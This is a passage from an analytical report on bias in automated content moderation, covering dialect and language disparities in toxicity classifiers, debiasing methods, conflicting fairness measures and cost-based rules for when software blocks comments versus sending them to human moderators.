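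Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested the effect of swearing more broadly. They trained transformer classifiers on the Hatebase and Founta datasets and applied them to 50,000 tweets that were very likely in African American English. In about 6,000 of the tweets that contained swear words, they then replaced those words with milder ones of similar meaning.

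| | With swear words | With milder words |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase classifier: offensive | 96% | 64% |
| Hatebase classifier: hate speech | 2% | 2% |
| Founta classifier: abusive | 68% | 51% |
| Founta classifier: hateful | 28% | 5% |

Swear words clearly caused many of the flags. The edited tweets were still more than twice as likely to be labelled offensive as the 50,000 tweets overall (28 percent), but imperfect editing may explain part of that. In a check of 50 edited tweets, only 78 percent had lost every swear word and kept their meaning. Some replacements were also fairly rude. "Brittany dry ass" became "Brittany dry butt", and both classifiers gave it the same label as before. *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* repeated the experiment and again found that milder words reduced the flags, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the choice of replacements.

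Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues searched the 50,000 tweets for four kinds of AAE grammar, such as "he be" for a habitual action or "don't never" as a double negative. The Hatebase classifier labelled 25 to 29 percent of the tweets with each kind offensive, about the same as for all the tweets. But all the tweets were probably in AAE, so this doesn't show whether the same sentence would score lower in Standard English. The category that included double negatives also had only 138 tweets.

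If swearing causes much of the unequal scoring, switching from a classifier to a word list won't help, because the list flags the same words, as the filtering of the C4 web pages showed.

### What raters know and believe

Raters usually don't know who wrote the tweets they rate. Sap and colleagues tested whether this affects the ratings by giving 1,351 tweets to three groups of raters. The first group saw only the tweet, the second saw the tweet and its inferred dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. The table shows how often raters in each group called an AAE tweet offensive.

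| | Offensive to the rater | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| With inferred dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| With likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9 to 23.2 percent. Besides information about the author, the raters received instructions explaining that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, with the n-word and the suffix "-ass" as examples. Raters may have been following that hint or, as the researchers note, trying not to seem prejudiced. The experiment shows that ratings depend on what raters are told, but it can't show that the lower figures are correct, especially as about three quarters of the raters were white.

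In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had people rate posts and asked them about their own politics and beliefs. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post.

Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, so hiring more black raters may not solve the problem alone. In the study with 571 posts, conservatives rated AAE posts as slightly more offensive than liberals did. The study with 15 posts found no such difference, likely because its AAE posts contained no swearing, while many of those in the larger set did. Conservatives also found swearing more offensive in ordinary posts, so they may have been reacting to the swearing more than to the dialect.

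Beliefs mattered much more when the posts were hostile to black people. The higher raters scored on a standard questionnaire about racist beliefs, the less offensive they found these posts (a correlation of −0.51). Black and white raters differed only slightly, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. Two panels with the same racial mix could therefore label racist posts quite differently if their members held different beliefs.

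Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's toxicity scores with people's ratings of how racist the posts were. On posts hostile to black people, the scores correlated slightly better with the ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). This is weak evidence that Perspective's scores reflected the first group's views, because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance and a toxicity score isn't meant to measure how racist a post is.

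Outsiders can't trace the cause of Perspective's treatment of African American English (AAE) any further. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did not document who its raters were or what they believed. The cause could be the raters, their instructions or the comments they saw.

### LLMs and dialect

All these moderation results come from classifiers built before LLM moderators were common. Most of the newer research on LLMs and dialect does not measure moderation.

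*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models on 17,479 AAE tweets and their Standard English translations. Depending on the model, the two versions received different sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) in 15 to 53 percent of pairs. When choosing how to continue an AAE sentence, the models tended to prefer Standard English. This preference was strongest for double negatives such as "ain't nobody", whereas Harris and colleagues had found that grammar had little effect on abuse labels. A model that misreads the tone of AAE might also misjudge whether a comment is abusive, but a sentiment test can't establish that. Translation can also change a tweet's tone, which may account for some of the differences in labels.

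The direction of any bias is also uncertain. Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that two chatbots refused fewer requests when the instructions were in AAE, and more when the user claimed to be black. A site that wants to know how its LLM moderator treats AAE would have to test it on labelled comments from its own users.

### German

The evidence on German is unusually direct because it compares the same content in two languages. Nogara and colleagues machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective in late 2023. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a site with a threshold of 0.7 would have removed about ten times more tweets in German than in English.

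Machine translation might have toned down the insults, so the researchers also compared Italian tweets with English translations and found almost no difference in scores. They then translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher than the English ones. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher, although such summaries are rarely abusive in any language.

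More than 10 percent of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries fell on a handful of exact values, identical to eight decimal places, while scores elsewhere were spread smoothly. This suggests a fault in the model, but the researchers couldn't find the cause. Letters such as "ä" and "ü" weren't responsible, since German tweets without them had the same pattern. The word "die" ("the" in German) was more frequent in tweets with the repeated scores, but the pattern remained in tweets without it or the other words they checked.

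Nogara and colleagues also report that the gap between the two versions was largest for tweets with high German scores, with a correlation of 0.9, and conclude that the bias is worst for those tweets. That conclusion is less secure because the gap is the German score minus the English one. Most English scores were close to zero, so the gap would rise with the German score almost automatically.

This bias can badly distort comparisons between countries. One study of Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory, for example, used Perspective and found German messages more toxic than English ones. Some or all of that difference may come from the classifier.

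A classifier can give inflated scores in one language and still rank posts within that language well. On HateDay's random tweets, Perspective's average precision was higher in German than in English, although that test used the identity attack score instead of the toxicity score. A German site therefore mainly needs its own score threshold.

### Insults and harmless words outside the United States

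Perspective can also miss abuse because it doesn't recognise a word. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found that a common Hindi obscenity followed by "let it go!" scored 0.10, while the English equivalent scored 0.97. A tweet about "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists, scored 0.18, but 0.71 when they spelled the insult out as "prostitutes in the press". Perspective also made the opposite error, scoring "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74, compared with 0.17 for "You are a Californian!"

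The researchers had found such words by searching 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines for words that were unusually common in one country's high-scoring tweets. They put each word into 33 test sentences in place of "person" and grouped the words by how they changed the score. They then asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were.

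Raters in India found words that seemed to wrongly raise Perspective's score, such as "muslim" and "feminist", no more offensive than words that barely changed it. They did find local insults like "presstitute" offensive, although these had raised the score only slightly. Nigerian raters, however, judged a group of words including "feminist" and "maggot" slightly more offensive than the group the researchers had expected to contain missed insults. Developers in other countries can therefore misjudge which scores need correcting.

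The Hindi example is a single sentence, and it predates the multilingual model that Jigsaw introduced in December 2021. That model did much better than the older service on Jigsaw's own test of mixed-language comments. But the test result is an average over many language pairs, so it can't show whether a particular Hindi insult now gets a high score.

### Gaps between languages and countries

HateDay, the test on random tweets from a single day, compared eight languages. The table gives average precision in percent.

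| | Perspective | Best open-source classifier | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.7 | 16.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Spanish | 34.1 | 11.6 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| German | 18.8 | 19.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Portuguese | 14.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Indonesian | 11.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 10.2 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| English | 10.1 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Turkish | 6.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

Using the best model for each language, Tonneau and colleagues report an average of 23.1 percent for the five European languages and 9.3 percent for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. French and Spanish account for most of the gap. English, which has the most training data, did no better than Arabic or Indonesian. Turkish had the lowest result, but Perspective didn't officially support it.

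Average precision also rises when hate speech is more common, which makes the languages hard to compare. About 1.0 percent of the German tweets and 0.3 percent of the Indonesian tweets were hateful. The best German result was about 19 times what a random ranking would achieve, and the best Indonesian result was about 37 times. The classifier isn't necessarily worse at Indonesian, although a moderator would still find more false positives at the top of the Indonesian list than at the top of the German one.

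The two small LLMs also had lower average results in the three non-European languages than in the European ones, although these models are a poor guide to current LLM moderators.

Results can differ as much between countries that share a language as between languages, so a single figure for English hides variation between countries. In HateDay's four country samples, Perspective's average precision was 42.9 percent in India, 12.3 percent in the United States, 9.1 percent in Kenya and 8.6 percent in Nigeria. India's higher precision is partly due to its larger share of hate speech, but the targets differed too. In the Indian sample, 41 percent of the hate targeted religious groups, mostly Muslims, compared with none in the Kenyan sample.

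Perspective's closure will probably affect some languages more than others. In German, the best open-source classifier was already as good as Perspective. In Indonesian and Portuguese, the best open-source one had less than a third of Perspective's average precision, and Tonneau and colleagues found none built for Kenya. Sites in those places will depend more on how well LLM moderators handle their languages.

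## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

Developers have had the clearest success by changing the training data, either by adding harmless comments that name the affected groups or by correcting biased labels. Training methods that don't change the labels have done little to reduce dialect bias, and written instructions help some LLM moderators but not others. None of these remedies can make an imperfect classifier equally fair to two groups by every measure if abuse is more common in one group's comments than in the other's.

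### Adding harmless examples

If "gay" appears mostly in insults in the training data, the classifier also needs examples of the word in ordinary sentences. Dixon and colleagues took such sentences from Wikipedia articles. For each of the identity words most over-represented in toxic comments, they added enough article text to lower the toxic share of examples containing the word to that of the whole training set. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short.

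By the earlier estimate, about 370 of the 640 training comments containing "gay" were toxic, so that word alone would have needed roughly 3,200 more harmless examples. The researchers added 4,620 examples in all, less than 4 percent of the training set. They didn't have to pay raters to label them, because almost nothing in a published article is toxic. In a check of 1,000 examples, 99.5 percent were harmless.

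To measure the effect, they compared the false positive rate for template sentences containing each identity word with the overall rate and added up the gaps. The total fell by 29 percent. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages instead raised the total slightly, so the improvement came from the choice of examples. AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments fell only from 96.0 to 95.9 percent.

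However, more than two thirds of the gap remained, and the method helps only with words that someone has thought to list. Dixon and colleagues also expected more trouble with words like "white" and "black", which have many unrelated uses. More examples also cannot settle whether a reclaimed slur is acceptable when that depends on who is speaking.

### Penalising signs of dialect

Another approach is to stop the classifier from using certain cues. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, did this for African American English (AAE). In their system, an encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, which a classifier uses to classify the tweet as abusive or not. A second model, the adversary, uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in AAE. Training adjusts the encoder to make the adversary's predictions as close to random as possible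 while keeping the numbers useful to the classifier.

On the Founta tweets, the method reduced the share of acceptable AAE tweets wrongly labelled abusive from 20.9 to 17.7 percent, while overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On the Hatebase tweets, the false positive rate for AAE rose from 38.3 to 42.6 percent. That is a difference of only two or three tweets, because raters had called 97 percent of the AAE tweets in the test set toxic. Training data labelled this way gives a classifier almost no examples of harmless AAE. The method also didn't help on a separate set of 20,000 AAE tweets.

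The adversary's accuracy fell by no more than about 10 percentage points, so much of the information about dialect remained. With further training, the classifier became much worse at detecting abuse. Words typical of African American English overlap with words common in tweets labelled abusive, so removing evidence of dialect also removes some evidence of abuse.

### Why automatic correction did little for dialect

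Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested two more kinds of automatic correction on the Founta tweets. One trains a simple helper model alongside the main classifier. The helper's only input is the suspected source of bias, such as swear words or the probable dialect. Since the helper already accounts for those cues, the main classifier gains less from relying on them. Developers discard the helper after training. The other method keeps only a third of the training data, for example the tweets that are hardest for a model to classify, because shortcuts such as "swearing means abuse" often fail on those.

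The researchers compared these methods with relabelling, in which they changed some of the training labels. The results in the table are percentages, except those in the last column.

| | Acceptable AAE tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Ratio of black to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 1.74 |
| Helper model for dialect | 16.1 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 1.67 |
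| Hardest third of the data | 13.7 | 11.7 | 6.4 | 1.84 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 1.53 |

The helper model barely changed anything. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives on AAE but slightly widened the ratio between black and white authors. (Nobody had labelled the tweets in the last three columns for toxicity, so those columns show bias only if black and white authors write abusive tweets equally often.)

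A helper model for swear words had a larger effect, cutting the false positive rate on tweets containing swear words from 65 to 44 percent. But overall accuracy fell from 94.2 to 89.7 percent, and the false positive rate on tweets that mentioned minority groups rose from 10.2 to 14.0 percent.

Developers designed these methods to stop models from relying on shortcuts to predict correct labels. In toxicity data, some of the labels are probably wrong. If raters labeled friendly tweets in African American English (AAE) as abusive, a classifier trained on those labels will still learn to label such tweets abusive, even if it avoids every shortcut.

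### Correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues looked for suspect labels by assuming that a tweet in AAE and its translation into white-aligned English should get the same label. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, translate the AAE tweets that raters had labelled toxic. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, about 12 percent.

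Relabelling reduced the dialect bias more than any of the automatic methods did, but F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 92.3 to 91.6 percent. Some of that fall may not reflect worse performance, because the test labels contain the same bias and a classifier that reproduces less of it scores lower.

Three of the researchers checked 50 of the new labels and agreed with 84 percent on average, which suggests that around 150 of the 954 changes were wrong. GPT-3 also removed swear words as it translated, so some tweets may have passed because of politer wording rather than the change of dialect. Zhou and colleagues advise against using their method on a real site. They recommend human translations and raters who speak AAE, both of which cost far more.

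### Choosing whose judgement to predict

Correcting labels means deciding whose opinion is correct. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a site make that decision openly. Its model predicts how each individual rater in the training data would label a new comment. The site then describes a jury of twelve, for instance six women and six men, with three black members. The software picks matching raters at random, predicts their labels and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and uses the median result.

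On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary classifier's predictions of individual raters' labels were off by 0.90 on average, and the jury model's by 0.61. The gain was largest for black raters, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given the raters' groups but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling differences between individuals, and a jury's demographic make-up only partly determines its verdict.

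Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share among the training data's raters. On average, the juries reversed 14 percent of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that people disagree about. This shows that the choice of jury affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were fairer. A site could also choose a jury that shares its prejudices, which is why the researchers want sites to publish their juries' composition.

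A site can also vary the jury by topic, so that more women judge comments about women. The paper's sample code identifies the topic by looking for hashtags such as "#metoo". This is a small word list, so it would miss a misogynistic comment without such a hashtag.

Jury learning requires a dataset that records who the raters are, which raises privacy concerns. Small groups may also have too few raters. Only 54 of the 11,262 raters in the test data were Hispanic conservative men. Adding black jurors may also do little to reduce bias against AAE, because black and white raters judged AAE posts similarly in the study described earlier.

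A site using an LLM could try to get a similar effect cheaply by telling the model to judge as a certain kind of person. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) found that political personas changed which content models labelled harmful but hardly changed overall accuracy, so a site that checks only accuracy could miss the shift. The study also doesn't establish that a model with a conservative or liberal persona judges as real conservatives or liberals would.

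### Giving an LLM context or instructions

In an early test, telling LLMs who wrote a post and asking them to reason step by step brought only limited improvement in how they judged reclaimed slurs. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took tweets in which non-binary people used slurs without hostility, and inserted different slurs to make new test posts. Six transgender or non-binary raters judged whether each post would be harmful if the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, and again if the writer didn't.

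The LLMs did worst on posts whose text suggested that the writer belonged to the group, with an F1 of at most 0.24. This probably exaggerates the problem, because F1 tends to be low when few posts are harmful, as was presumably the case here. Even so, the models made poor use of one of the best available clues.

In Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs, definitions helped four systems and made two worse. ShieldGemma improved mainly by becoming more lenient. Similarly, when Mazzoni and Failla gave Laya past moderation decisions, it often flagged more or fewer posts without getting better at telling violations from acceptable posts. A site that gets fewer complaints after adding an instruction should therefore check whether it is also missing more abuse.

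Telling a model which dialect a text is written in can increase its bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 rate 2,019 AAE tweets and their Standard English translations for traits such as rudeness and intelligence. The models generally rated the AAE versions less favourably, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together. Naming the dialects in side-by-side comparisons widened the gap further for two of the models. When the models rated tweets one at a time, naming the dialect slightly reduced the bias in two of them.

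An instruction to be fair often reduced the gap, but the effect varied with the wording and from run to run. Fine-tuning one model to give both versions the same rating narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others. These results come from ratings of traits, not moderation decisions, but they suggest that a site should have an LLM score comments separately rather than rank them against each other.

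A site can also tell an LLM to score different groups equally. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called FairToT, which puts different group names into the same sentence and compares the LLM's scores. If the scores vary too much, FairToT prompts the LLM again with an instruction to keep them within 0.02 of each other. In the paper's example, the scores for black people, white people and immigrants change from 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 to 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73.

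The new scores are nearly equal because the prompt requires it, so this isn't evidence of better judgement. By the published formula, the example contributes only about 0.01 towards the 0.35 needed to trigger a correction. Nearly all the rest would have to come from implausibly large swings on other sentences. Equal scores aren't always right either, because "The Jews control the banks" repeats an antisemitic conspiracy theory and "The Swiss control the banks" doesn't.

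### Separate thresholds

A site can use a different threshold for each language, community or kind of comment without changing the classifier. In the eight-comment example used earlier to explain bias measures, no single threshold sorts every comment correctly. Thresholds of 0.7 for comments that mention the group and 0.4 for the others sort all eight correctly.

Each threshold needs its own labelled sample, and samples for small communities may contain too little abuse for a reliable estimate. A new threshold also can't correct a classifier's poor ranking of comments. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 for political incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold.

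### Why the measures of fairness conflict

Separate thresholds can equalise error rates between groups, but a site has to decide which rates to equalise. Dixon and colleagues use a standard called equality of odds, under which each group has the same recall and the same false positive rate. Suppose a site receives 1,000 comments from each of two groups, and 20 percent of group A's comments are abusive, compared with 10 percent of group B's. The middle column below shows the results under equality of odds. The last column shows the results when group B's threshold is raised until group B's precision matches group A's.

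| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Acceptable comments | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| Abusive comments flagged | 160 | 80 | 60 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 80 | 90 | 30 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Precision | 67% | 47% | 67% |

If error rates are equal, an acceptable comment is equally likely to be flagged in either group, but more than half the flags against group B are wrong, compared with a third of those against group A. If precision is equal instead, a flag is equally likely to be correct for either group, but an acceptable comment from group A is three times as likely to be flagged as one from group B, and the site misses more of group B's abuse.

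If two groups have the same recall and false positive rate but different shares of abuse, their precision must differ, because of the formula given earlier for the odds that a flag is correct. The only useful exception is a classifier that never flags an acceptable comment. A third option is to equalise the share of comments flagged in each group, but this conflicts with equal error rates. When error rates are equal, the site flags 24 percent of group A's comments and 17 percent of group B's.

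Which measure a site should equalise across groups depends on who is harmed by a mistake. If the site removes flagged comments automatically, equal false positive rates protect acceptable comments from both groups equally. If moderators use a flag as evidence against a writer, precision matters more, because it determines how far they should trust the flag. A site worried about threats may care most about equal recall. All these measures depend on the raters' labels. If raters mistake one group's friendly comments for abuse, that group will appear more abusive than it is, and equalising the measured rates will preserve the mistake.

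### Do group-specific rules treat people unequally?

The main objection to group-specific rules is that two people could post the same sentence and only one would have it removed, because of who they are. The site would also have to ask people for their race or sexuality, or guess. Guesses would often be wrong, since dialect inferred from tweets was only weakly correlated with the race people reported. And anyone could claim to belong to a group to get more lenient treatment.

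Defenders can reply that a single rule already treats people unequally when the scores are biased. For example, using the same Perspective threshold for German and English was stricter on German speakers. The same words can also mean different things depending on who says them, as with reclaimed slurs.

The reply is convincing for languages, where a site can measure the bias and doesn't need to know anything about the writer. It also works for communities that set their own rules, because the same rules apply to everyone who posts there. It is much weaker for thresholds based on a writer's race or sexuality, which would require sensitive data about every user. Even members of the same group also disagree about which uses of a slur are acceptable.

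## When should software block, and when should a person decide?

Software should block a comment without human review only when the comment is so likely to be abusive that an occasional wrongful block is better than having a person check every such comment. It should leave up comments that are unlikely to be abusive and send the rest to a moderator. The thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does, how much work a review takes, and how often moderators are wrong.

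### The rule with a perfect reviewer

Suppose a classifier gives a comment a calibrated score p, so that p really is the chance that the comment is abusive. Let W be the cost of blocking an acceptable comment and M the cost of missing an abusive one. Leaving the comment up costs pM on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)W. Blocking is cheaper when

p > W/(W + M)

A site that considers a wrongful block four times as bad as a miss can set W = 4 and M = 1, and should then block above a score of 0.8. If it considers a miss four times as bad as a wrongful block, it should block above 0.2.

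If a reviewer is always right and costs R per comment, review is better than leaving the comment up when R < pM, or p > R/M. It is better than blocking when R < (1 − p)W, or p < 1 − R/W. With R = 0.3, the site should leave up comments that score 0.3 or less, block those that score 0.925 or more, and have a person review the rest.

| Score | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of blocking it | Cost of a review | Cheapest choice |
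|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.60 | 0.30 | Leave up |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Block |

Having a reviewer raises the threshold for automatic blocking from 0.8 to 0.925, because doubtful comments can be sent to the reviewer instead. Review reduces the expected loss most at 0.8, where blocking a comment and leaving it up are equally bad. If a review itself carried a loss of more than 0.8, no comment would be worth reviewing.

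### Putting numbers on the costs

The limits depend only on the ratios between the three penalties, so doubling all three changes nothing. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tried to measure these ratios from users' ratings. In their study, 68 people rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a fictional platform's decisions about 40 tweets. On a scale from −100 to 100, missed hate speech averaged −28.1, a wrongful flag −16.7, and passing the tweet to a human moderator −4.8.

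If a correct decision does no harm, these ratings mean leaving up comments that score 0.17 or less and blocking those that score 0.71 or more. These thresholds are much stricter than those in the example because participants minded missed hate speech more than a wrongful flag. Lammerts and colleagues conclude that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished, but the ratings show the opposite. The ratings don't account for moderators' wages or their exposure to abuse.

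The rule works only with calibrated scores. All six general-purpose LLMs in *Safety-Flag* were overconfident, so their raw scores would lead a site to block too much without review. *Safety-Flag* tested a correction that converts each score to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and divides by a number fitted to labelled texts. This cut the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size. The divisor ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, depending on the model. A raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 with the smallest divisor and 0.62 with the largest, so a comment whose raw score seemed high enough to block should go to a reviewer in both cases. However, half the test items were harmful, so a site where abuse is rare would have to fit its own correction.

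Unfamiliar text can leave very few cases that software should decide alone. Lammerts and colleagues trained three classifiers on one set of tweets, then used the survey ratings to calculate how confident each classifier should be before deciding without a person, again assigning zero harm to correct decisions. People would have had to decide 20 to 32 percent of cases on tweets from the same source, but at least 98 percent on tweets from another dataset, because the classifiers made so many confident mistakes there.

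### Reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers are sometimes wrong. If a reviewer misjudges the same share e of abusive and acceptable comments, a review costs R + e × (pM + (1 − p)W) on average. With the same costs as before, the range of scores worth reviewing shrinks quickly as e rises.

| Reviewer's error rate | Leave up to | Block from |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.925 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.85 |
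| 30% | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The lower limit moves most because most low-scoring comments are acceptable, and a careless reviewer will block some of them. The range disappears at an error rate just over 31 percent.

Error rates of this size are realistic for borderline comments. In the Reddit community mentioned earlier, moderators disagreed on 29 percent of removed posts. If each moderator made mistakes independently, that would correspond to an error rate of about 18 percent. Following the majority of three reviewers would reduce errors, but three reviews at 0.3 each would add up to 0.9, more than a review can be worth in this example. A site might still want several opinions before banning someone or dismissing a threat, because mistakes there do far more harm.

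Reviewers also get worse at the job as the work exhausts them. OSHwiki, a reference site on workplace safety, lists emotional exhaustion, desensitisation and detachment among the risks for online content reviewers. A desensitised reviewer will presumably miss more abuse. A site can check for this by mixing comments with known answers into the queue, as Wulczyn and colleagues did with their raters. It can also write more detailed guidelines, which greatly improved agreement in the rating experiment described earlier.

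### A layered system

These calculations suggest putting the cheapest method first and saving people for the comments where they make the most difference. The top layer is a short word list that blocks automatically. With the costs in the example and a perfect reviewer, an entry belongs on it only if at least 92.5 percent of the comments it matches on that site are abusive. An administrator can check this by reading 50 past matches and keeping the entry if at least 47 were abuse. (A sample that small leaves some doubt, so an entry that barely passes deserves a second look.)

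This is worth doing even for terms that seem unmistakable, since only 6 percent of the matches for the violent phrases in the Twitter search described earlier were hate speech. A word-list entry that is right about half the time can still be useful if it holds comments for review instead of blocking them.

A classifier scores every comment the list doesn't block, and moderators read those that score between the site's two limits. Moderators also handle appeals, which are necessary because a classifier can be wrong with high confidence, and a system that sends people only the uncertain cases would never show them those mistakes. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) warns that such mistakes can happen with reclaimed words and counterspeech.

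Word lists need appeals too, as Reddit's rule-based filter, AutoModerator, shows. Communities use it extensively, especially large ones, according to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024). MIT Technology Review describes a 2016 discussion of Donald Trump's remark about grabbing a woman's genitals. AutoModerator would flag posts for the language they were discussing, and the writers had to ask moderators to restore them. Appeals correct only the wrongful blocks that someone contests. To find missed abuse, a site needs reports from readers and regular checks of a random sample of low-scoring comments.

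*EGS* (Fei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a graded word list with a classifier in much this way, though it screens pupils' questions to a chatbot, not comments. The researchers began with about 20,000 harmful keywords and ranked them by how strongly each one indicated an unsafe text. They measured this with an odds ratio, the odds that an unsafe text contains the word divided by the odds that a safe one does. A word found in 10 percent of unsafe texts scores about 11 if it also appears in 1 percent of safe texts, but only 1.3 if it appears in 8 percent.

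EGS blocks a question immediately if it contains one of the top-ranked, "severe" words. It considers the remaining, "moderate" words only after a classifier has assessed the context. The classifier scores each sentence separately and keeps the highest score, so a long harmless passage can't hide one abusive sentence. EGS lets the question through at scores up to 0.04 and blocks it above 0.92. For scores in between, it instructs the chatbot to give a safe, educational answer, where a comment site would bring in a moderator.

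Fei and colleagues chose the thresholds 0.04 and 0.92 because they gave the best F1 on validation data. F1 doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does, so a comment site shouldn't copy these thresholds. On Fei and colleagues' own test set, EGS had an F1 of 0.85, and the better of two guard models had 0.74. But the test set came from the same collection as EGS's training data, and one of the guard models did slightly better than EGS on two general safety benchmarks.

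### Which comments should moderators see?

Moderators often start with the comments that score highest. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this with starting from the most uncertain comments, which score closest to 0.5. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia comments and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on a million news comments. In each test, the software sent between 0.1 and 20 percent of comments to a simulated moderator who was always right, and classified the rest.

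They measured how efficiently each method used the moderator's time by the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would otherwise have got wrong. The accuracy of the whole system is then

combined accuracy = classifier's accuracy + share reviewed × efficiency

For example, a classifier might be 95 percent accurate, with people reviewing 5 percent of comments. If the classifier would have got 40 percent of the reviewed comments wrong, and the reviewers correct all of those errors, combined accuracy is 97 percent.

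Sending moderators the comments the classifier was unsure about, instead of the highest-scoring ones, improved efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. Moderators who read the highest-scoring comments mostly confirm what the classifier already got right. The whole system improved much less, by about 1 point of AUC and 5 points of average precision. But on Wikipedia comments, choosing what to review affected AUC more than any change to the classifier did.

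The efficiency advantage reversed when moderators reviewed a larger share of comments, and it reversed sooner on news comments, where toxicity was rarer. The classifiers made more wrongful flags than misses, so a moderator who started with the comments scored most toxic eventually reached many of the classifiers' mistakes. Because the moderator was simulated, the experiment can't show how real people would cope with a queue of only hard cases.

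Starting near 0.5 also makes sense only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. With W = 4 and M = 1, moderators should start at a score of 0.8, where a review is most valuable. If a site blocks comments only with a moderator's approval, moderators should read the highest-scoring comments first, because every abusive comment stays up until someone reads it.

LLM moderators differ in how well their confidence indicates which of their answers are wrong. When people reviewed the half of the *Safety-Flag* items on which a model was least confident, the error rate on the other half was 4.4 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 13.6 percent on all items. For OLMo-2-7B, it was 24.7 percent, compared with 32.2 percent on all items. Rescaling the confidence scores can't improve these results, because it doesn't change which items the model is least confident about. Mazzoni and Failla likewise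 found Jev's confidence useful for choosing what to review in several settings, but Laya's was less useful.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict when an LLM's answer is wrong. The second model uses the probabilities the LLM assigned to its answer, the confidence it stated, and whether it answered "inconclusive". The LLM can give that answer either because evidence is missing or because the policy is unclear. A site can send cases with missing evidence to a senior moderator and treat cases with an unclear policy as a sign that its rules need rewriting.

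With GPT-4o mini on a text dataset, the second model sent 148 cases to reviewers, compared with 331 for the best simple measure of confidence. Bachar and colleagues, several of whom work for the moderation company Zefr, report that this cut the cost from $132 to $38. Their formula overstates the saving because it counts each caught error twice, first by leaving out its cost and then by subtracting that cost from the total. If the site pays only for reviews and missed errors, their figures imply a cost of roughly $120 with the second model, $220 with the simple measure and $127 with no review at all. Both methods caught about 100 of the LLM's 150 errors, so the second model's main benefit was that it needed fewer than half the reviews. Even then, review saved little money because the researchers priced each one at 64 percent of the cost of an error.

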